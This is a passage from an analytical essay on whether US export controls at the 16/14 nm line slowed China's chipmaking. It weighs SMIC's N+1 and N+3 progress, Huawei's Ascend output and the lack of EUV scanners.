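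The evidence is weaker for manufacturing. N+1 chips were on sale before October 2022, so SMIC had moved below 14 nm before Washington set the line there. Some of the gains that Chinese state media cite also have other causes. Global Times presents a doubling of chip exports in 2026 as a sign of technological progress, but a worldwide memory shortage has pushed up prices. SMIC attributes its record sales partly to power, controller and specialised memory chips for AI equipment, and many of these chips do not need an advanced node.

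The dates are the best evidence for the opposite view, that controls kept China behind. SMIC reached 14 nm about four years after TSMC reached the equivalent node, and its N+3 process came about five years after TSMC's 6 nm process. In 2022 Jones thought SMIC could tighten its 7 nm process to about the 6 nm level by 2023, and he described almost exactly the changes that Ahmad and Wagner later found in N+3. Those changes took two years longer than he expected.

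China's output of AI chips is also small. If an Ascend has about half the computing power of an H100, the 572,000 that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 are equivalent to 286,000 H100s, or a fifth of the Colossus 2 data centre. A Chinese think tank cited by Zhang estimates that China accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the world's demand for AI chips but only 6 per cent of the supply. The extra patterning in N+3 must also make it more expensive than TSMC's 6 nm process, though SMIC's costs are not public.

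The two views are compatible. The controls cut Chinese customers off from better suppliers, which gave domestic companies more orders and more practice, but restrictions on equipment limited what those companies could make. The limit has had the larger effect so far, at least for AI computing. The 16/14 nm line accounts for only part of that limit. Governments had denied SMIC EUV scanners before they drew the line, and the lack of those machines best explains why N+3 was so difficult.

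The line failed to stop China's advance, because SMIC was already past it and has kept going. It has been more effective at raising costs, which phone makers can bear more easily than developers of large AI models. This effect has been hard to measure because TSMC's dies and Samsung's memory softened it for Huawei for years. The TSMC dies should be gone by 2027, so shipments that year will give the first fairly clean measure of what China can produce by itself.
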